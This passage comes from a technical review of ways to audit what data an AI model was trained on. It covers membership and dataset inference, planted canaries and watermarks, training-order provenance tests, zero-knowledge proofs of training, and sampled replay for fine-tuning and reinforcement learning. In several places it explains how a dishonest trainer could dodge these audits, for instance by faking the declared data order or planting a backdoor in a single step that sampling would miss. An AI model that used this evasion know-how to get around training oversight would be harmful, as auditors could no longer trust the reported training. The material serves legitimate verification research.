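Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested LiRA on a larger scale than earlier researchers could manage. They trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and used 128 reference models in most tests. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random document from the training data scores higher than a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

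For models that trained on each document once, with an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest model. Training on the same data repeatedly raised the AUC of a model with 140 million weights from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. But developers of large language models often use each document only once.

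Even the most confident answers were often wrong. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores for the 140-million-weight model, 287 were not in its training data. The result for a single document could also change if the researchers trained the same kind of model with a different seed. Documents used late in the run were easier to identify, which fits what Choi and colleagues observed.

LiRA also requires training. Its 128 reference models take about 128 times as much compute to train as the model under test, so an auditor who has the transcript and that much compute could repeat the run instead. Another test, RMIA, compares the document with many others and needs only a few reference models, but it was less effective in Hayes and colleagues' experiments. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still identifies the need to train reference models as the main obstacle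 to routine audits. Tests without reference models take little compute, but several studies that Hayes and colleagues cite found them barely better than guessing when the comparison was fair.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) adds that researchers have overstated LiRA's success. Its advantage shrinks for models trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting, and its positive results become less reliable when few of the tested documents were in the training data. Suppose a trainer used 100 of 10,000 documents, and a test flags 20 percent of the used documents and 5 percent of the others. The test would flag 20 used documents and 495 unused ones, so about 96 percent of the flagged documents would be unused. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank documents by risk, not to decide whether a particular document was used.

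### Pooling many documents

Averaging a weak signal over many documents makes it stronger. Dataset inference does this for a whole collection, such as an author's complete blog. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) adapted the idea to language models after finding that the AUC of one popular membership test ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across random samples of documents.

One method combines several membership scores into a weighted sum, then compares the average sum for the suspect documents with the average for documents that the model certainly did not train on. Suppose the averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to judge a single document by. With 2,000 documents in each group, the difference is 0.1 × √(2,000 ÷ 2), or 3.2 times its standard error, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The tester needs the model's word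 probabilities but does not have to retrain it.

This calculation assumes that the two groups differ only in whether the trainer used them. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, showed that this is hard to arrange. They collected posts by a single blogger, shuffled them and divided them into three groups. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on one group, then used dataset inference to compare the two groups left out of training. In all five versions of the experiment, the method wrongly indicated that the model had trained on one of these two groups, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

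The groups differed slightly because each post had its own subject and vocabulary. A small classifier could barely tell them apart (AUC of 0.52 to 0.59), but the difference was enough to make the test give wrong results. An author could also exploit this weakness by supplying unusual posts for comparison.

Zhao and colleagues generated the comparison texts. GPT-4 paraphrases did not work because a classifier could distinguish them from the originals almost perfectly, partly by their frequent use of words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". The researchers instead trained a text generator on part of the suspect collection and had it complete passages from the rest. They then trained two classifiers to separate real from generated text. One used only the text, while the other also used the suspect model's membership scores. If the second did better, they took this as evidence that the suspect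 model had trained on the real text. They report reliable detection and few false positives on collections ranging from one author's blog to Wikipedia.

### Why a low loss is not proof

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection. To show that a result is unlikely to be a false accusation, the accuser has to know how the model would have behaved if it had been trained on everything except the disputed document. Outsiders can't find this out for a commercial model, because they have neither the rest of the data nor the money to train the model again.

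Researchers therefore substitute other documents for the missing model, and Zhang and colleagues find problems with each choice. Articles published after the trainer collected its data mention newer events, which alone may make them harder for the model. Articles from just before and just after the collection date are more alike, but testing them gives no information about older articles, and the stated date may be wrong. An author's unpublished drafts differ in quality from the final version.

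Publishing a text also affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of her books would still assign a higher probability to sentences about Harry Potter than to sentences about Leo Osborne, because so many people have written about Harry Potter. This difference would falsely suggest that the trainer had used the books.

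Zhao and colleagues' generated texts reduce differences in style but don't solve this problem, because nobody has quoted or reviewed a generated text. The objection is weaker for an obscure blog than for a famous novel, but it means a small p-value from dataset inference cannot settle a lawsuit unless the comparison group is convincing.

### Marks planted in advance

A data owner can create a fair comparison by adding something random to the text before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a random string, called a canary, in a web page's code, where readers won't notice it. If the owner draws the string from a large set of equally likely alternatives and nobody copies it elsewhere, a model that has not trained on it is no more likely to rank it highly than any of the others.

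The owner later measures the model's loss on all the alternatives and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the rule is to accuse the trainer when the real canary is among the k lowest of N strings, then

probability of a false accusation ≤ k ÷ N

With 10,000 strings and k = 100, this is 1 percent, whatever else was in the training data. The owner should publish a commitment to the list and the chosen string beforehand. Otherwise, the owner could look for a string to which the model happens to assign a high probability and claim to have planted it.

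Canaries can show that a trainer used a page, but not that it didn't. A trainer may strip hidden text while cleaning the data and still use the rest of the page, or a string that appears once among trillions of tokens may leave no measurable trace. An owner also can't add a canary to a page that trainers have already collected.

A watermark spreads the random mark through the text. The owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and publishes text that favours green ones. A model that trains on enough of this text will also favour them slightly. Zhang and colleagues describe a passage with 28 green words where ordinary writing would contain about 9. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. They cite work that detected watermarked training data when it made up 5 percent of the text. But a single owner's work is far less than 5 percent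 of a frontier model's data, so watermarks are more promising for detecting use in fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues also accept long verbatim quotations as evidence if the text is hard to guess and the prompt does not give it away. But the earlier deletion experiments showed that a model can sometimes complete a passage exactly after training only on fragments or near copies of it. Models also don't reproduce most of their training documents verbatim. Hayes and colleagues could not get their model to reproduce any of the 713 documents that LiRA had correctly identified. For the most exposed document, they estimated that a 90 percent chance of reproducing it would take about 230,000 attempts.

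### The training order as a random mark

Most trainers already add randomness by shuffling their data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this random order to test whether a model comes from a particular training run. The test is meant for a developer who suspects that a competitor's product is a fine-tuned copy of the developer's model.

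Models remember recent documents better than early ones. The tester therefore takes a sample of passages from the run, measures how probable the suspect model finds each one, and calculates the rank correlation ρ between these probabilities and the passages' positions in the training order. If the order was random and the suspect model has nothing to do with the run, the true correlation is zero. For n passages, the tester calculates

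t = ρ × √((n − 2) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

and looks up how often chance would produce a value that large. A correlation of 0.01 gives t = 1 with 10,000 passages, which means nothing, but t = 10 with a million, which is overwhelming evidence. Subtracting the probabilities from an unrelated model removes some of the variation between easy and hard passages, and cut the number of queries by a factor of about ten.

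The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases. The trace also survived further training. An OLMo model with 7 billion weights still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ after training on another 544 billion tokens, although the test needed 64 million tokens of queries, which would take one H100 roughly 40 minutes at 40 percent utilization.

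The test also uncovered a false statement about training data without repeating any training. According to the documentation for one Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, the model was trained on a dataset with duplicates removed. But its probabilities matched the training order of the version that still contained duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

The tester needs at least part of the training data in the order it was used. A trainer could disclose only the order of its Wikipedia articles, for example. The test works best with the model's word probabilities, but estimating them from the model's text responses also gave low p-values. The test is much weaker when the tester has only text that someone has already published. One version, which counts phrases shared with the training data, needed several hundred thousand tokens. A more sensitive version needed only a few hundred, but it involves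 repeating the last part of the training on reshuffled data.

An auditor has to make sure that the trainer didn't choose the declared training order after training. A dishonest trainer could sort any set of documents by how probable the finished model finds them, declare that as the training order and easily pass the test. Deriving the order from a hash of the data, as Choi and colleagues propose, prevents this. Even then, a strong correlation shows only that the model is connected to the declared run, not that the trainer used every declared document or that it used no others.

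### Predicting the model without some of its data

Zhang and colleagues' objection would be much weaker if someone could calculate how a model would have behaved without a given document. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a way to do this without retraining the model for every question. One of its examples is an artist who wants to know whether the presence of their work in the training data caused a model to produce a similar image.

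Many earlier methods assume that removing two documents changes the model by the sum of their separate effects. This assumption fails when the documents are near copies of each other. Suppose removing either one alone raises the model's loss on some text by 0.1, because the other remains, but removing both raises it by 0.6. Adding the separate effects gives only 0.2. Gunn's method also includes the effects of pairs and larger groups of documents.

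To do this, he gives each document j a number wⱼ, which is 0 if the trainer uses the document normally and 1 if the trainer removes it. The model's answer to a question is then a function f of all these numbers, and a Taylor series approximates it:

f(w) = f(0) + effects of single documents + effects of pairs + effects of triples + …

A dataset of a billion documents has about 10¹⁸ ordered pairs, far too many to store. Gunn therefore stores random summaries:

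1. Before anyone asks a question, the trainer runs the training procedure k times. Each time, it gives every document a random number and tracks how the weights would respond if it changed all the documents' influence in those proportions.
2. To answer a question, someone runs the k stored results on it, looks up the random numbers of the documents to be removed, and combines the two into an estimate.

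The method relies on an assumption that Gunn calls stability. Roughly, the effects of larger and larger groups must shrink quickly. If T⁽ʳ⁾ contains the terms for groups of r documents, then for every positive number B,

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) ÷ Bʳ

where the function α describes how sensitive the model's answer is to its data. Gunn proves that if this holds, the error after removing d documents is at most ε × α(4√d), with probability 1 − δ. The trainer can make ε and δ as small as it likes by using more computation. The methods that assume additive effects offer no such option, because more computation doesn't make the assumption true.

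However, the preparation is expensive. Gunn's proof uses k = 16m ÷ ε² runs, where m is a number that grows slowly as δ shrinks. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 83,000 runs, each of which costs more than ordinary training. Fewer may be enough, since Gunn used k = 500 in his experiment. But even 500 runs the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would cost at least $20 billion to $40 billion. Retraining without the disputed documents would be cheaper unless people had more than 500 questions.

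In a tiny experiment, Gunn trained microgpt, a minimal language model, for 1,000 steps on a list of names, after slightly changing its optimizer and one of its functions. The effects of larger groups shrank fast enough to satisfy the assumption. He then predicted what the model's loss on the name "max" would have been without the 18 names containing the letter x. Including pairs and triples gave better predictions than single effects alone, though he says the best prediction was so close partly by luck. The method's usefulness for large models depends on how stability changes with the size of the model or dataset, which he did not test.

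The method is also poorly suited to audits because it needs the complete training data and the correct code. It can estimate how a declared document affected the model, but it can't reveal an undeclared one.

### Why non-use is harder to show

A positive result from a statistical test can be strong evidence that a trainer used particular data, but a negative result is usually weak evidence that the trainer didn't. Suppose a test detects 20 percent of the documents that a trainer used and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. A positive result multiplies the odds of use by 0.20 ÷ 0.01, or 20. A negative result multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.8.

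To support a claim that data wasn't used, a test must detect nearly every case of use, including those the trainer tried to hide. A trainer could paraphrase the text, or use it early in the run so that later training weakens its traces. Pooling many documents helps, as in Shetty and colleagues' test for whole datasets, but no such test can rule out the use of data that the auditor hasn't thought to look for.

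| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization between checkpoints | Declared data in order, and all checkpoints | 1.3% of training | Use of most of the declared data |
| Membership inference with reference models | The document, word probabilities, and similar data and training code | About 128 training runs in the largest study | Use, but only weakly |
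| Dataset inference | Many documents, word probabilities and a matching comparison group | Running the model on both groups | Use, if the comparison is fair |
| Planted canaries | A random string published before training, and word probabilities | One short query per alternative string | Use |
| Watermarks | A secret key, text marked before training, and the model's outputs | Generating and counting words | Use, if the marked share is large enough |
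| Verbatim extraction | The model's text output | Up to hundreds of thousands of prompts per document | Use of the text or of close copies and fragments |
| Training order | Part of the ordered data, and word probabilities or text responses | 100,000 to 256 million tokens of queries | Use: the model comes from the declared run |
| Gunn's deletion method | All the data and the training code | At least 500 training runs in the experiment, then little per question | Neither: it estimates the effect of data known to be in the run |

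## Can a cryptographic proof take the place of repetition?

Replaying every segment can rule out undeclared data, which statistical tests cannot do, but it requires showing the auditor the data and the weights. A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid that disclosure. The trainer does extra computation to produce a certificate that the run followed the declared procedure, and anyone can check the certificate without seeing the data or the weights. Such proofs already work for small models, but proving a training step takes hundreds of times as much computation as the step itself, and often much more.

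### What the proof states

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, define such a proof as one that shows that the trainer correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset. The auditor knows the training procedure and two commitments, c_D and c_W. The trainer proves that it knows a dataset D, weights W and a seed such that

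c_D = Commit(D), c_W = Commit(W) and W = Train(D, seed)

An honest trainer can always produce a valid proof, a false statement has a negligible chance of passing, and the auditor learns nothing else about D or W. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the procedure stays public because the auditor needs it to check the proof.

The proof covers every step, so a trainer could not add 250 undeclared documents at any step. The trainer could still include them in the committed dataset, which the auditor can't read. To show that a certain book is not in that dataset, the trainer needs a further proof. Like full replication, a proof of training doesn't show where the data came from.

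### Why checking can be cheap

An auditor can check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the trainer claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Using Freivalds' algorithm, the auditor picks a random column r, say (1, 2), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Br is (17, 23), and both A(Br) and Cr are (63, 143). If the trainer had changed the 50 to 51, Cr would be (63, 145), which doesn't match A(Br). The check would miss this error only if the second number in r were 0, which is extremely unlikely if the auditor draws from all numbers of up to 77 digits.

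Multiplying two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes 4.4 trillion multiplications. The check takes about 800 million.

A zero-knowledge proof has to do this without showing the auditor the matrices. Most systems for large models use the sumcheck protocol, which checks a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a billion terms take 30 rounds. In each round, the auditor sends a random number and the trainer answers with a short polynomial. A trainer who claimed a false total has to send a false polynomial at some point, and because it agrees with the true one at only a few values, the next random number almost certainly exposes it. At the end, the trainer proves that the one remaining value fits the commitment to the matrix, which cryptographers call opening the commitment.

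The trainer can also compute the random numbers from a hash of its own messages, so that anyone can check the proof later. This would be unsafe with replay, because a trainer could retry until it got a favorable draw. With a cryptographic proof, a false claim is so unlikely to pass on any one try that retrying is impractical.

### Why producing the proof is expensive

These checks need exact arithmetic, so the trainer works in a finite field, a set of whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. Multiplying two of these takes many smaller multiplications, which usually run on the chip's ordinary integer units and leave its fast matrix circuits idle (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026).

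Every multiplication in the forward and backward pass becomes a constraint, an equation that the trainer's numbers must satisfy. The sumcheck protocol can check a whole matrix of constraints at once, but the trainer still has to recompute the model in finite-field arithmetic and commit to the intermediate values. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, that takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* adds that gradients, the optimizer's state and random sampling make proofs of training much larger than proofs that a finished model gave a certain answer.

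Some functions cannot be written as additions and multiplications. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, have the trainer split each input z into its absolute value |z| and a sign s, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The proof then needs only multiplications:

z = |z| × (2s − 1) and ReLU(z) = |z| × s

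For z = −3, these give 3 × (−1) = −3 and 3 × 0 = 0.

The trainer needs lookup tables to prove that the exponentials in a language model's attention layers were computed correctly. The proof shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. One table for all inputs would be enormous, so the trainer splits each input into parts. For example, e^(−3.7) is e^(−3) × e^(−0.7), so two tables with ten entries each can replace one with a hundred. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses five tables with 65,536 entries each.

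The proof also needs fractions converted to whole numbers, so Sun and colleagues multiply every number by 65,536 and round. For example, 1.5 becomes 98,304. The proof therefore covers a slightly different calculation from the floating-point one a GPU normally does. This hardly matters for a single answer from a finished model, but in training the rounding differences grow from step to step, and the weights from the proved calculation would not match the ones the trainer released. To make them match, the trainer would have to use the proof's arithmetic from the start of training.

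### From a thousand weights to 13 billion

In 2023, Garg and others proved the training of a simple classifier, a logistic regression with about 1,000 weights. Sun and colleagues proved training steps for a network with 10 million weights. Their treatment of ReLU let the trainer combine similar operations from different layers and steps in one proof, regardless of their order in training. Combining operations within a single step cut the proving time from 49 seconds per step to 6, and combining them across at least 16 steps cut it to less than one second per step.

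Kaizen, a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image classifier of similar size. But it combines the proofs from successive steps into one short proof, and the trainer does not have to fix the number of steps in advance.

Liao and colleagues' system, now called VeriLoRA, handles models with up to 13 billion weights by proving only fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The updates are small, but the trainer still has to prove the passes through the frozen model. Proving one step on a single training example took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds.

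The table compares these systems. The figures for Garg's system and Kaizen come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and those for *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* come from Xia and colleagues. The hardware varies, so only large differences mean much.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and others | 1,000 weights | The training | 10 minutes, plus an hour for commitments | 30 seconds |
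| zkDL | 10 million weights | Training steps, alone or in groups | 0.8–6 seconds per step | 0.2–6 seconds per step |
| Kaizen | 10 million weights | Training steps | 15 minutes per step, plus 4 for commitments | 0.13 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | 3–13 billion weights | One LoRA step on one example | 2–4 minutes, plus 3–9 for commitments | 2–4 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Size not stated | LoRA steps | 17–31 seconds per step | Under 0.2 seconds |

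Xia and colleagues also ran VeriLoRA themselves and compared it with ordinary training. For the 7-billion-weight model, proving a training step took 5,000 times as long as running it with 64 tokens of text, and 11,100 times as long with 2,048 tokens. The second figure looks too high, because the ordinary step would then have taken only 23 milliseconds, and the A100 they used would need about 90 milliseconds for the forward pass alone, even at its maximum speed. Elsewhere, they put VeriLoRA's slowdown at about 1,000 times, which is more plausible.

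Proving one step at 2,048 tokens took 253 seconds, so proving a run of 1,000 such steps would take 70 hours. The training itself would take less than ten minutes at 40 percent utilization.

Checking the proof took 40 seconds in the test, also longer than repeating the step. An auditor who is allowed to see the data and weights should therefore repeat the step. A proof makes sense if the trainer wants to keep them secret, or if one short proof covers many steps.

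### Proving the result instead of the run

Tan, Gascón and colleagues point out that if the trainer must prove every step, its work grows in proportion to the number of steps. Liang and colleagues avoid this by proving only how well the finished model performs. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's average loss on them. Because the weights are already fixed, the trainer cannot tune the model to those texts.

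The researchers estimate that, for a text of 512 tokens, generating a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. To get these figures, they added up separate timings for the main operations, measured on artificial numbers, and interpolated some of the timings for the larger models. At 131 seconds per text, proving the results of a test with 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours.

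This could confirm a reported score when the auditor isn't allowed to see the weights. Although its name stands for "proof of training", it doesn't show how the trainer obtained the model. A trainer who stole the weights or trained on forbidden data would still pass. The auditor could ask for the model's loss on a disputed document, but would then struggle, like any outsider, to find a fair comparison.

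### Is a proof at frontier scale possible?

Shavit wrote in 2023 that such proofs could not handle long series of updates to models with billions of weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Baker and others that proving a run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. For Llama 3.1 405B, the proof would cost $20 trillion to $40 trillion at the rental prices used earlier. Even at VeriLoRA's roughly 1,000-fold slowdown, it would cost $40 billion to $80 billion.

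Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do not dispute that this rules out proving a whole run. In June 2026, they proposed that the trainer instead record hashes of its intermediate values during training and later prove a small random sample of the work. Two older schemes for outsourced training, VeriML and zkMLaaS, already prove only sampled steps, but for much simpler models. The new protocol works like this:

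1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the model and procedure. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one step on them and proves that it followed the private description.
3. In every later step, the trainer's GPUs compute the Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate values per layer, such as the layer's input and output. The trainer publishes these roots in a chain.
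4. A device on the network hashes the messages that pass between the trainer's machines.
5. Once the record is final, the auditor reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
6. The trainer reloads the weights for those steps and repeats the calculations on ordinary GPUs. It then proves that the selected numbers belong to the published roots, match the network messages and follow from one another.

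Without the network device, a trainer could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. Ideally, the auditor would own the device. Until such devices exist, the trainer's own network cards could do the hashing with signed software, but the auditor would then have to trust the cards' manufacturer.

The proof also hides the model's design, unlike the earlier systems. The auditor learns little more than the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

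### Checking the GPU's own arithmetic

The protocol checks the floating-point calculation that the GPU actually did. The proof splits each number into its sign, power of two and digits, and verifies that the GPU multiplied, added and rounded correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition.

Freivalds' algorithm doesn't work here, because computing A(Br) and Cr involves adding numbers in different orders, so the results round differently even if C is correct. The auditor instead picks 4,605 random entries of each matrix product, and the trainer proves those in full. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most 0.99^4,605, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the sample includes an error 37 percent of the time. The researchers concede they have no firm guarantee against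 such small changes, though the changes might also show up in the network messages or in later layers.

### Where the low overhead comes from

For a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, the protocol would add an estimated 2 to 10 percent to the trainer's costs. Most of this is the cost of deterministic computation, and hashing accounts for 0.5 to 1.5 percent. The proofs would cost another $326,000:

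| Proof | Cost of each | Suggested number |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | $60 | 500 |
| Six layers in a row | $360 | 100 |
| All 126 layers, forward and backward | $14,000 | 10 |

The price of the largest proof is calculated for a sequence of only 2,048 tokens. If the run had 100,000 steps, an average step would contain about 76,000 such sequences. An H100 at 40 percent utilization could process one sequence in about 13 seconds, but proving it would occupy 1,024 GPUs for seven hours. The proof would take about two million times as much computation as the work it checks, even though it covers only a sample of the entries. The total is low because almost none of the run would be proved, so it does not contradict Baker's estimate.

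The odds of catching a cheat are therefore the same kind as with replay. If the trainer used α times as much data as it declared and spread the extra data evenly, Q random checks of the input would catch it with probability

1 − α^(−Q)

If the trainer used twice the declared data, seven checks give a 99 percent chance of detecting it. If the trainer used undeclared data in just one of 100,000 steps, the same formula gives about 460,000 checks, more than there are steps. A backdoor planted in one step would therefore probably go undetected.

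A limit on computation is easier to enforce. Each proof can include a running total of operations and show that the total is below the declared maximum. The machines exchange messages in every step, so the network device can count the steps. A model larger than declared would not match the committed weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking such a limit would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

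### What the researchers measured and what they left out

The researchers measured only the part of the trainer's overhead that comes from determinism, and only on a small model. They estimated the overhead from hashing and storage, as well as the speed of the proofs. They assume each GPU can prove a million constraints per second, which they say may be optimistic. Their count of 90 constraints could be anywhere from 50 to 150.

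No one has yet proved a backward pass in native floating point for a complete language model. The researchers consider this the riskiest part of the plan and are aiming first for a model with one million weights. If it is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They still expect a working version within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips.

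The trainer may also need more storage than the budget allows, which is 81 terabytes for the weights from the last 100 steps. To answer questions after the run about any of its steps, the trainer would have to keep the weights from every step or recreate them exactly from checkpoints.

The protocol covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. For mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2, the trainer would also have to commit to and prove the choice of weights for each token. For reinforcement learning, the trainer would have to prove that the model generated the texts it trained on. If a run spans several data centres, different parties may control the connections between them, and the auditor could not watch every connection.

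The network device also can't observe traffic between chips in the same machine, so it would miss the exchanges that tensor parallelism requires there. The researchers also expect faulty chips to cause roughly 100 to 1,000 unnoticed errors in a run of this size, and a dishonest trainer could try to pass off its own changes as such errors.

Most of these gaps look like engineering problems, but together they rule out cryptographic proofs for many of the best models of 2026, so auditors would still need to replay parts of those models' training.

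### What special hardware could change

Xia and colleagues measured where the time goes in six proof systems and found no single bottleneck. In VeriLoRA's 7-billion-weight test, opening commitments took 47 percent of the proving time with 64 tokens but only 26 percent with 2,048. Lookups took 27 to 39 percent. A chip that made openings instantaneous would therefore make the 2,048-token proof only about 1.35 times faster. One GPU program they reviewed made sumcheck eight times faster, but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster.

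Existing accelerators also don't fit the task well. Of 20 designs in the review, nine mainly speed up two operations that matter more in other kinds of proofs, and none focuses on lookups. Researchers tested only three on neural networks, none of them a language model. One of the best results came from software that runs the proof on a GPU's matrix circuits, 36 times faster than an ordinary GPU program. If VeriLoRA's whole proof sped up that much, a 1,000-fold slowdown would fall to about 28-fold. That might be acceptable for a small fine-tuning run with secret data, but not for a frontier run.

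Fine-tuning also lets the trainer commit to the original weights once and reuse the commitment, because those weights never change. Initial training doesn't allow this because all the weights change at every step. In VeriLoRA, opening the original weights took about 11.5 seconds regardless of the length of the text.

A change in number format might help more than a new chip. If the model used whole numbers, the GPU's ordinary calculation would supply the values for the proof, and Freivalds' algorithm would work again. Xia and colleagues cite the company Attestable, which works with 8-bit integers and proves the output of a 31-billion-weight model at 53 tokens per second on one H100. An earlier system handled about 2.5 tokens per second for a model less than half that size. Both systems prove the outputs of trained models, not the training itself. OPEN-1B was trained mostly with 8-bit integers,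 which reduced its quality somewhat, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model trained entirely this way.

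## Do the checks work for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

Most of the methods so far were designed for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a large, fixed collection of text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples, and many also apply reinforcement learning, which trains the model by trial and reward. Replay works well for fine-tuning because the runs are short and take little compute to repeat. Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates its own training data during the run.

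### Fine-tuning with open records

Small falsifications matter more in fine-tuning than in pre-training. The 250 documents that can plant a backdoor would be a tiny share of a pre-training dataset, but about 12 percent of a set of 2,048 examples. There is also little or no later training that might weaken their effect. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a fixed tolerance is as risky as it is late in a pre-training run.

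*ReplayAudit* requires an exact match on the trainer's type of chip, so it doesn't need a tolerance. At each step, the trainer records hashes of the batch and the full training state, along with the loss, the learning rate and the size of the update. The state includes the optimizer's averages, the random number generator and the position in the data, because a replay that lacks any of these can diverge from the original run. The trainer saves this state every few steps and seals the record before the auditor draws the steps to check.

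In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted three falsehoods: a wrong loss, a wrong update size and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps to replay. The first seven passed, but for the eighth the trainer had reported an update size of zero and the replay gave 0.085. The audit stopped there after 145 seconds; the training had taken 363. Separate checks aimed at the other two falsehoods caught both, and an honest run passed. In further tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly.

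Deterministic computation slowed training of the 7-billion-weight model by 13 to 50 percent, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts. Hashing and saving added less than 1 percent.

Sampling saves little for a run this short. If five of 100 steps are false, the auditor needs 37 random draws for a 90 percent chance of finding one. With a checkpoint every five steps, those draws would fall in about 18 of the 20 segments, so the auditor might as well repeat the whole run.

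### Fine-tuning a secret model

A company that fine-tunes its own secret model for a customer will not hand over the weights for replay. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, propose AFTUNE, which replays parts of the run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can sign a statement of what code it ran. Training entirely inside one is impractical. Even a fairly small image classifier took 31 times as long, and large language models do not fit in the protected memory. AFTUNE therefore trains on ordinary GPUs and uses a protected CPU only for the checks:

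1. The company publishes a hash of the original model, and the customer supplies the data and settings.
2. The software divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps.
3. During training, the company stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer.
4. After training, the customer picks some blocks. The protected CPU checks their stored numbers against the hashes, repeats the calculation and reports only whether the results agree within a tolerance.

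Each block's output must match the next block's input, so if every block is correct, the whole run is correct. For Llama 3.1 8B with 2,048 examples and blocks of four layers and eight steps, recording increased the training time from 63 to 76 seconds and used 146 gigabytes of storage. Checking one block took 48 seconds, so checking ten would take eight minutes, much longer than the training, although several CPUs could share the work.

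Jin and colleagues calculated the detection rates from the sampling formula instead of measuring them. If the company skips half the steps, checking 5 percent of the blocks catches it 99 percent of the time. If it corrupts a tenth of the examples and packs them together, checking 20 percent of the blocks catches it only 36 percent of the time. The researchers raise this to 98 percent by checking only the blocks that take in the data, but the corrupted examples fill just two of those blocks, so the customer would have to check about 85 percent of the data blocks.

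The tolerance seems safe for the weights, since planting a backdoor in the researchers' attacks required changes far larger than the rounding noise. It is less safe for generated text. In 16-bit arithmetic, changes to a model's intermediate values could alter its output and still be small enough to pass as noise, so the researchers recommend using at least 32 bits to check generated text.

AFTUNE requires the customer to trust the chip's manufacturer. Cryptographic proofs such as VeriLoRA's avoid this, but take far more computation.

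### Why reinforcement learning is different

In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several responses to each prompt and a program gives each response a reward. In its simplest form, the method compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose 4 of 16 responses to a mathematics problem are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. The average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average gives correct responses an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones an advantage of −0.25, so the update makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely. If the trainer falsely rewards one wrong response, the average rises to 0.3125 and all 16 advantages change.

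The trainer cannot commit to these responses before the run, or derive a seed from them, because each one depends on the model's current weights. It can commit in advance to the prompts, the reward program and the rule for random seeds, and then to the responses as the model generates them. The auditor has to check both that the model generated the responses and that the trainer computed the update correctly.

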